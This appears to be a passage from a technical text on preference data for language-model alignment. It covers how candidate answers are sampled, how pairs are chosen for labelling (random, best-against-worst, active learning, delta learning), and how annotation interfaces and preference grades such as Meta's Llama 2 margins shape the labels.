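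*HelpSteer3-Preference* covers a wider range of models. Wang and colleagues paired answers from 17 models, ranging from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 with 340 billion, and three to five people judged each pair. Seventeen models can form 136 pairings, so an even spread would give each about 300 records. Some pairings are very unequal, and their labels may show little more than that a large model beat a small one. The pool is limited to models whose terms allowed commercial use of their answers and that were popular in August 2024, so it dates quickly.

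The largest pool is in a Chinese-language dataset by Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*. They had 65 models, with between 0.5 and 236 billion parameters, answer every prompt. Comparing every answer with every other would take 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so they reduced each candidate set to five in three steps:

1. The language model Qwen2-7B turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content.
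2. An algorithm called K-means sorted the 65 lists into five clusters of similar answers.
3. The researchers kept the answer nearest the centre of each cluster, except that GPT-4's answer always represented its own cluster.

Five answers give ten pairs, less than half a per cent of the number from all 65. Clustering prevents near-copies from filling the set, and taking the answer nearest each cluster's centre tends to exclude outliers. However, K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, even if the 65 answers are all similar. The clusters may also reflect length or wording more than approach, depending on what the lists of numbers capture.

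GPT-4 wrote the prompts in this dataset, supplied one answer to each and chose the labels. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it, and the same concern applies to UltraFeedback. Jin, Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students label 300 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them between 79% and 89% of the time, at least as often as the students agreed with each other. However, this check might not reveal a bias that affects only pairs containing GPT-4's own answer.

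Mixing models also brings in differences of style, which can become tied to quality. And it adds variety only where the models themselves disagree.

### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much models disagree on questions that people disagree on. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would want a reply that draws on their faith while others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, people who wanted a religious one can't show that by choosing among them.

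The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help with public speaking. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each person saw 20 prompts. Every prompt came with four short answers. Three differed along a dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

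About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the answer at the other end 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices.

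People varied widely within each of the five countries, but there was little difference between countries. The researchers then had 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, answer the same prompts 20 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

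Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model got on each dimension, and the 41% is the share of people who scored at least that high on both. It doesn't mean that people disliked 59% of the models' answers. Most people's scores lay near the middle, so a small shift in the lowest model score could change the percentage considerably.

The survey also contains contrary evidence, because participants often picked the default Llama answer. They did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers excluded these choices from the main analysis because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two of the four options. Including them shifted the scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country still preferred answers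 nearer the survival end. In four of the five countries, people chose the default about half the time or more, so a lack of alternatives does not mean that most people were dissatisfied.

Leaving out those choices also makes the individual scores less precise. Of the 20 prompts that each person saw, about seven concerned each of the two dimensions. For a typical American, fewer than three of those seven would remain. With so few choices, someone who chose at random could easily score far from the middle, so part of the apparent variety between people is due to chance.

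Lowering the temperature from 1 changed how often the models expressed each value, but with no consistent trend. The study tested only temperatures from 0 to 1. Changing the language had a clearer effect. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When introducing a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating answers in one language and translating them into another might add further variety.

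### Four answers in one reply

Their main proposal is negatively correlated sampling, which means generating candidates together so that including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They did this with a short prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and otherwise only explains how to mark where each answer starts.

With ordinary sampling, the model writes each answer without access to the others, and the probability of a set is the product of four separate probabilities. When a model writes all four in one reply, each answer depends on those before it:

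p(set) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × p(y₄ | y₁, y₂, y₃)

If the first answer is secular, the instruction to be diverse makes a second secular answer less likely. This works without changing the model, which can already write the rarer kinds of answer but doesn't do so by default.

For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o at T = 1 produced four separate replies that all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one said the user might need a break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested working for just five minutes, and one said life isn't all about productivity. The method worked less well for Qwen2.5-72B, whose four joint replies all cheerfully agreed to chat, much as its separate ones had.

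Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one answer in a set of four expressed a given value. Averaged across models, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although neither appears in the prompt.

Drawing more answers to get the same result would be inefficient. If each separate answer has the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in a set of four implies a chance of about 4% per answer. Reaching 60% coverage would then take about 23 answers per prompt, and more if the traditional answers were concentrated on a few prompts.

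### What the models learned from each kind of set

To test whether coverage matters for training, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked with language models, often about values or controversial subjects. PRISM was designed for variety, and its opening answers come from 21 models sampled at temperature 1. These models are older than the 21 in the survey. The researchers kept PRISM's opening prompts and compared three sets of candidate answers for each: the original answers, four that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated separately at temperature 1, and four that the same model generated jointly.

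GPT-4o then chose the answer that best fitted one of the four values, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct closer to the intended value after DPO than before. 50% means no change.

| Intended value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, joint answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
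| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Answers that one model wrote together gave better results than answers that 21 models wrote separately. The comparison covered two sizes of Llama, three training methods and a fourth method that only put examples in the prompt. Joint answers did best in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was the 8B model with examples of survival values in its prompt, which scored 42.8% with joint answers and 49.4% with the separately written PRISM answers.

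Ties are a likely reason for the weak results with separate answers. If all four candidates express the same values equally, GPT-4o has no basis for choosing between them. In these cases the researchers picked one of the tied answers arbitrarily, so training on such records is much like training on random labels. The comparison with PRISM is harder to interpret because PRISM's answers were also limited to 256 tokens and came from weaker models.

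### How strong the evidence is

The AI judge that measured coverage, GPT-4o, made mistakes. On the survey's hand-labelled answers, it was right 80% to 84% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, depending on the language, and 88% to 91% of the time about survival and self-expression. Coverage is sensitive to false positives because one is enough for a whole set to count. If no answers were traditional but the judge wrongly labelled 4% of them that way, coverage would still be about 15%, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The rise from 15% to 60% is harder to explain as judging error because the same judge assessed both kinds of set. However, some joint answers may have been easier to classify because they expressed values more openly.

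In the training experiments, GPT-4o both chose the labels and assessed the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is fair because they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences at all from each candidate set. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between sets, but the experiments don't show that models trained on joint answers serve real people with traditional or survival values any better. For example, someone may want a reply that takes their faith seriously but dislike one that reads like a summary of what religious people believe.

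The study also measured only two dimensions of values, using a prompt that called for diverse values. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their positive result weaker than their negative one. Two dimensions are enough to show that ordinary sampling misses something important, but not that joint generation captures most of what people disagree about. The instruction may even do harm on factual prompts. Converting 350 °F to Celsius doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a model that has to produce four different answers might vary the tone or give wrong numbers.

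Joint generation can leave traces in the text, much like the "10-score" phrases. In one test, a model was given jointly generated answers as examples of secular-rational replies. It opened its own answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective", and twice called itself a critical thinker. For their own dataset, the researchers added an instruction to leave out such openings and to make each answer readable on its own.

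### The Community Alignment dataset

The dataset, *Community Alignment*, contains 233,319 comparisons (PRISM has 27,172) by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same candidate answers. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, which gives three preference pairs if developers pair the chosen answer with each of the others.

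Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the candidate answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the four candidates were generated jointly and the fourth was the model's default answer. In later turns, all four were generated jointly. Using one model keeps differences between companies' models from influencing the choices, but it also limits the dataset to the range of values that model can express convincingly. The choices came from people, unlike the labels in the training experiments, and Zhang and colleagues expect the most meaningful test of their method to come from future work that uses these human choices.

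## Choosing which answers to pair

A set of n candidate answers contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 10 pairs for five answers and 79,800 for 400. People can label only a few of them, often just one per prompt, so developers need a rule for choosing. They can pick pairs at random, or they can give every answer a provisional score, using an existing reward model or a language model as judge, and use the scores to choose pairs. If they choose by score, annotators can't correct scoring errors in the pairs that are left out.

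### Random pairs

Choosing pairs at random needs no scores and favours no kind of answer. It works well when most pairs are worth labelling, which isn't the case if the candidates are very similar. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 28% of random pairs differ by less than half a standard deviation. Annotators often disagree about pairs that close, which cost as much to label as more useful ones.

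Random pairs sometimes work better than pairs chosen by reward score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes tests with six answers per prompt from models other than the one being trained. In several cases, DPO worked better with two randomly chosen answers than with the two that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest.

### Best against worst

Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest gives the widest possible gap in score. This rule is based on the assumptions that a wide gap makes a pair useful for training and that the scores of extreme answers are accurate. Developers often use it to build training pairs without human labels, typically from five answers per prompt.

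Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more candidates doesn't help, even though the best of 400 answers is usually better than the best of five. They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained the same model with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The table shows the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the expected gap between the best and worst scores if scores follow a normal distribution.

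| Answers per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, so the rise from 5 to 20 answers may be due to chance. The later fall is harder to attribute to chance, especially as none of the three other models in the study improved steadily either.

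Xiao and colleagues explain the fall with the mathematics of extreme values. For large n, the highest of n scores lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean and the lowest about as far below it, where σ is the standard deviation. As n increases, the gap grows and the two answers become less typical of the model. Once the model has learned to order such an easy pair, the DPO loss is close to zero and further training on the pair changes the model little. Training loss was lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, but the resulting models were worse, which suggests overfitting. The derivation is loose because it puts ArmoRM's scores into the DPO loss, which actually uses scores from the policy. It holds only if pairs that are easy for ArmoRM are also easy for the policy.

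To find a better rule, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained four models on each kind. The best results usually came from rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean instead of the worst. The next table shows a follow-up with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 answers per prompt, in which the chosen answer was always the best.

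| Rejected answer | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 above | 42.3% |
| 2 above | 28.4% |

The three middle positions differ by less than one standard error, so the evidence is weak on whether two standard deviations is better than one, but it is strong against using the very worst answer or a near-tie. The worst answer does surprisingly large harm, since under a normal distribution it would lie only about one standard deviation further down. Real scores may have a longer lower tail, so that the worst of 400 answers is often broken text that the model would almost never produce again.

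Estimating a standard deviation takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues also propose a version that takes less computing. It rejects the worst of five random answers and chooses the best of all n. With this rule, more candidates did help, up to 100 or 200 per prompt, but the benefit is modest for the computing required. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 answers. Pairing the best and worst of five answers gave 45.2% in the researchers' own run and 48.2% in an earlier team's published result.

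### Pairs with a moderate gap

Some developers set limits on the score gap between paired answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIR*. For each prompt they had eight answers, four from other models and four from the model they were training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama called Tülu 3. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers then changed one property of the pairs at a time and compared the resulting models on six benchmarks.

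Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave the best average, 1.3 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The level of the scores mattered more than the gap. Pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or higher gave an average 9.4 points above pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or lower, with similar gaps in both groups. So a pair scored 9 and 7 is more useful than one scored 3 and 1.

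The third property was where the answers came from. Pairing one on-policy answer with one off-policy answer beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.4 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.6. But the mixture worked only if the preferred answer could come from either source. The researchers also trained models on pairs in which the preferred answer always came from the same source, and tested them on three of the benchmarks.

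| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| Always on-policy | Always off-policy | 23.4 |
| Always off-policy | Always on-policy | 15.9 |

The starting model averaged 16.9 on the same three benchmarks, so always rejecting its own answers left it slightly worse than before training. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise each answer's source from superficial patterns. When its own answers were always rejected, DPO also kept lowering the probability of everything it would normally write.

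A fixed limit on the score gap works only if a point means the same on every prompt, which may not be true if a judge spreads its scores widely for maths and narrowly for poems. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gap in standard deviations. But if all the answers to a prompt are equally good, their rule still selects two that are four standard deviations apart, and the difference between them may be noise in the scorer.

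AI models labelled the pairs in both studies, so applying the results to human labels is an inference. The advice against near-ties probably applies even more strongly to people. When Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, its annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of the choices they had marked "significantly better", but only 55% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Very wide gaps are also a poor use of human labels, because the annotator usually just confirms the scorer's ranking. Neither argument shows that a gap of 2 or 3 points, or a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, is the right setting for people.

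### Pairs the reward model is unsure about

Active learning means using the current model to decide which examples to label next. For preference data, developers usually ask people to compare the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the rationale that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. If the reward model puts the chance of answer A being preferred at 50%, the annotator's choice provides one bit of information. At 88%, it provides about half a bit on average.

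However, a reward model may predict 50% either because it was trained on similar answers and rates the two as equally good, or because its training data contained nothing like them. Labels help much more in the second case. To tell the cases apart, developers can train several small reward models on the same data and treat the spread of their scores as a range of plausible scores. The Bradley-Terry model converts that into a range of probabilities, as in this invented example.

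| Pair | Estimated score gap | Plausible gaps | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be close | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 45% to 55% |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | −2 to 2 | 12% to 88% |
| Probably unequal | 2 | 1 to 3 | 73% to 95% |

A rule that picks the pair with the widest range of probabilities would send the annotators the unfamiliar pair, while one that picks the largest gap that might be real would send them the probably unequal pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared both rules with the simpler ones. They had 30 open models answer the UltraFeedback prompts, used each rule to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model act as the annotator. They then used each dataset to train Tülu 3 with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The last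 row shows a fixed pairing that always counts a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's.

| Rule | Answers to judge per prompt | Gain with DPO, average of four tests | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Most uncertain | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
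| Large model over small model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO did worse with uncertain pairs than with random ones. Melikidze and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal here, because DPO needs a clear difference in quality between the two answers. The reward model did about as well with uncertain pairs as with random ones. The difference was under 2 points, which the researchers treat as noise.

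The rule that selected pairs with the largest plausible gap did well on both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones, although the advantage came mainly from AlpacaEval 2.0 and a test of truthfulness. The difference was smaller with two other training methods, because random pairs did well with them once the dataset was large.

Pairing the best answer with the worst also did well here, with 30 candidates. This may be consistent with Xiao and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the worst of 30 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, close to where they recommend taking the rejected answer. The comparison is rough because these candidates came from 30 different models.

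An earlier method, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), also prefers large gaps, but does so to find pairs on which the policy might be confidently wrong. DPO weights each pair by σ(score of rejected − score of chosen), using the policy's own implied scores. If the policy predicts a gap of 2, the weight is 0.12 when the label agrees and 0.88 when it disagrees. A pair with a large predicted gap therefore has a large effect on training only if the label shows the policy was wrong. With models of about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as annotator, choosing pairs this way raised win rates by 1 to 6 points over choosing them at random.

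*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. It trained each model in rounds on the model's own latest answers and found no consistent gain over random pairs, although each round with the rule took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma-2B on a harmlessness task, where some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities and the rule mostly prevented this. The extra computing would matter less if people did the labelling, since their time costs far more, but the rule would still have to improve results to be worth using.

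Differences between the candidate sets may explain why Melikidze and colleagues saw large gains and Oh and colleagues almost none. When the answers come from thirty models of very different sizes, a selection rule can avoid many bad pairs. One policy's answers to a prompt are usually much more alike, so any two may work about equally well.

Evidence from human labels is scarce and not encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a test of active methods on crowdworkers' choices between recordings of simulated control tasks. None of the methods beat its own random version, although some did when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels. The methods assume a single annotator, so disagreement between crowdworkers may have hurt their performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes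 that many active methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations is understudied.

### Why pairs go stale

A well-chosen pair may be of little use later, once the model has changed. Suppose a model often answers the oven question with 191 °C, and developers pair that mistake with the correct 177 °C. Once training has fixed the error, the pair is no longer useful. The model may also have started to make new mistakes that appear in no recorded pair, such as adding confident but false advice about fan ovens. The provisional scores become less reliable too, because the reward model that produces them was trained on the older answers.

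Meta's weekly collection of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat is the best-known attempt to keep pairs up to date as the model changes. It produced over 1.4 million comparisons while Meta trained five successive versions. But when Meta trained each version to imitate only the best answers of the version just before it, the third version became worse at writing rhymes, so later rounds brought back the best answers from all earlier versions.

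Collecting new labels throughout training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of on-policy answers before training starts and mix the resulting pairs with existing off-policy data.

Recent studies disagree about how much on-policy data matter. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own answers. With answers from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports some cases in which off-policy answers raised performance and on-policy ones did not. It argues that the diversity and quality of the candidates also matter, perhaps more than their source. He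 and colleagues found an advantage for mixed pairs, which fits this view because a mixed pair has one answer typical of the policy and one that the policy might not have written.

### Pairs from two weaker models

Off-policy pairs can work even when both answers are poor. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. They trained Tülu 3 with DPO on pairs from two small Qwen models, always treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, with answers from much larger models and GPT-4o labels costing about $10,000, gave 63.0. Even answers from the 1.5-billion model, which scored 11 points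 below Tülu 3, raised the average by 2.1 points when paired with answers from a 0.5-billion model.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a score of 63.9. Training it to copy the chosen answers from weaker models lowered the score to 56.1, while using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues prove a simple version of the idea for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and is more accurate the closer it is to the true direction. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The better teacher is closer to the true direction, so part of the difference between the two teachers points that way. The teachers' errors also move the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions these errors rarely line up with the student's own. The argument fails when they do, which may be more common among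 real models trained on similar text.

To see how large the quality gap between paired answers should be, the researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu 3 on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse. In those pairs, both answers were much better than Tülu 3's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

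In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training a stronger model on answer pairs from a 7-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered its score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Across the study's datasets, less than a quarter of pairs had one answer that matched the answer key and one that didn't. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong.

A large gap between two models doesn't guarantee a large gap between the answers in every pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, measured the two gaps separately for reasoning tasks, using an AI judge to rate each solution. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps gave about the same results as training on all 16,500. But in another experiment, maths scores rose slightly even when every chosen answer was wrong and every rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues think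 this suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. It could also mean that part of the gain doesn't depend on the labels.

Fixed pairings can also produce poor reward models. Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs that always preferred a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's, and they attribute its poor performance to a lack of variety in the data. A reward model trained on such pairs can also score well just by learning to tell the two Qwen models apart.

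DPO can greatly amplify a small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model wrote about six such sections per answer before training and 81 afterwards, turning almost every word into a heading. When both answers in each training pair had three sections, the number hardly changed.

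## How annotators compare answers on screen

Once developers have picked a pair, an annotator opens it in a web browser. The page usually shows the prompt or the conversation so far, the two answers side by side, and buttons or a scale for recording a preference. Developers decide what else appears, how finely annotators can express a preference, and whether they have to write anything. These choices affect what the label means.

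Most of the work is reading. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who reads the conversation and both answers in full, looks for corresponding passages, and goes back and forth between them before combining all the differences into one choice. A side-by-side layout makes corresponding passages easier to find, but people still have to remember one text while reading the other. The amount of reading can grow during a project. Meta's annotators for Llama 2-Chat had about 700 tokens to read per choice in the first weekly batch, counting the conversation and both answers, and nearly 1,300 in the fourteenth.

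### Order, names and instructions

People who are tired or undecided may favour one side of the screen, so software should place the answers in random order. Suppose careful readers prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, but in one comparison out of five the annotator just clicks on the left. A wins 68% of the time if it is always on the left, but only 48% if it is always on the right, which makes B look like the better answer. With random placement, A wins 58%. Randomising removes the advantage of position but not the careless clicks, which still pull the result towards 50%.

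Annotators should not see which model wrote which answer either, since they might favour a famous name. In Meta's final evaluations of Llama 2-Chat, people saw only the labels "Model A" and "Model B", assigned at random. On the French government's website compar:IA, visitors put a question to two unnamed models, read both answers and vote before learning which models they were. Hiding the names doesn't always work, because an answer may mention the company that trained the model, and regular visitors may recognise a model's habits.

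Visitors to such a site judge answers to their own questions, without training or detailed rules. Companies collect similar votes inside their products. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how noisy such data can be by reproducing a ChatGPT screen that offered him two answers with nearly the same content. Midjourney, an image generator company, shows users several pictures for each request and trains on the ones they select.

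Paid annotators usually get written instructions, which can change which answer they label as better. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but generally to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. A more complete answer that contains a false claim could therefore be preferred under the first instruction but not the second.

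For Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity, and matching the style of the original. They gave no formula for weighing these qualities and expected annotators to learn how through practice and feedback. For news articles, they asked annotators to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran, because the human-written summaries were originally bullet points.

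### One question in four formats

The oven question can show how response formats differ. Answer A gives the correct 177 °C in one line, and answer B gives 191 °C in friendly numbered steps. Suppose we add answer C, which gives 177 °C followed by a paragraph on the history of the Fahrenheit scale, and answer D, which gives only 150 °C. An annotator who has done the arithmetic might respond as follows.

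| Format | What the annotator enters | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | A | A over B |
| Graded strength for A and B | A is significantly better | A over B, with a strength attached |
| Ranking of all four | A, C, B, D | Six |
| Separate scores out of 7 for A and B | Accuracy 7 and 2, clarity 5 and 7, friendliness 2 and 7 | None until someone decides how to weigh the scores |

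Forced choice, where annotators pick the better of two answers, is the simplest method, but it doesn't record how much better they thought the answer was. Asking them to grade the strength of their preference records this with one more click. Ranking several answers produces more pairs for each answer read. Meta nevertheless had its annotators compare only two answers at a time, mainly because this let it collect the widest variety of prompts.

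Annotators who score qualities separately show what is good and bad about each answer but leave someone else to decide which is better. With equal weights, B would win 16 to 14, but if accuracy counted double, A would win 21 to 18. Developers who set the weights decide how much each quality matters, which annotators would otherwise judge case by case.

A single choice between two summaries does not record why an annotator preferred one. In an example published by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators compared summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The first summary mentioned the dresses and the problems with her bridal party but wrongly claimed that she was unsure about trying dresses on. The second was accurate but said only that she expected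 to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. Separate scores for accuracy and coverage could have shown whether they disagreed about the facts or only about which quality mattered more.

When Stiennon and colleagues evaluated their models, annotators rated each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, using written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 looked like. A summary that contained anything not in the original post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy. Rules like this make scores from different people easier to compare, though annotators need time to learn them.

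Some projects combine formats. Ouyang and colleagues first showed annotators each answer separately. Annotators gave it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. They then ranked all the answers. The researchers had originally asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but annotators had to speculate about how customers would use the text, so the researchers replaced that question with narrower ones that people could answer from the text itself.

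*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes much the same order for answers based on search results. Annotators first score each answer separately on basic requirements, including factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the answers side by side for overall preference. If the developers treat the first scores as a minimum standard, an answer's appeal can't make up for a safety failure.

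Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons as two datasets with different guidelines. In the safety dataset, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer answer. The published percentages therefore don't show how often annotators preferred the unsafe one.

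### When two answers are equally good

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to record ties on the ranking page, then dropped the tied pairs before training. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the data but discards the information that two answers were about equally good.

A developer could keep that information by counting a tie as half a win for each answer:

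loss for a tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training on tied pairs would then discourage the reward model from giving very different scores to answers that people judged equal. Forced choices would have a similar effect if many annotators judged the same pair, because their votes would split about evenly, but with one annotator per pair, the reward model is trained on a single arbitrary winner.

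Meta allowed no ties, but its lowest grade of preference was "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator could choose that label after reading both answers closely and finding them equally good, or because they didn't understand the subject. Developers might want to keep the first pair as a tie and send the second to someone more knowledgeable, but they can't distinguish the two cases from the label alone.

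### Using the strength of a preference

Meta's other three grades were "significantly better", "better" and "slightly better". To use the grades in training, its researchers added a margin m to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. Without a margin, a pair whose chosen answer is one point ahead has a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 3, the same pair has a loss of 2.13, and the chosen answer would have to lead by four points for the loss to return to 0.31. The reward model therefore learns to separate clearly different answers by more than similar ones. Meta tried two sets of margins. The last column below gives the final helpfulness model's accuracy on new comparisons.

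| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.7% |

The fall in accuracy comes mostly from the pairs themselves, since a model trained without a margin in a separate test also fell from 79.1% on the clearest preferences to 54.5% on the closest pairs. The small margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the large one raised it to 62.9%. The large margin helped most with clear preferences but slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Meta's researchers noted could be a problem for reinforcement learning algorithms that are sensitive to the spread of rewards.

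The grades also helped the developers see that candidate answers were becoming harder to tell apart. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators marked a larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better." This trend would have been harder to see with forced choice alone.

Stiennon and colleagues had annotators use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better, rather than how much better it was. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will confidently choose the one without it, although the improvement is trivial. In the Bradley-Terry model, a near-certain choice always means a large gap in score, so a confidence scale fits that model more naturally than a scale of strength.

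People also use confidence scales differently, so Stiennon and colleagues calculated a threshold for each annotator, above which they expected that person's labels to match the researchers' labels 80% of the time. They used only labels above the threshold to choose the best reward model. They trained on the rest too, because less confident labels were less useful but still better than none. The training loss used only which summary the annotator preferred, not the confidence values.

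### Why ranked pairs are not independent

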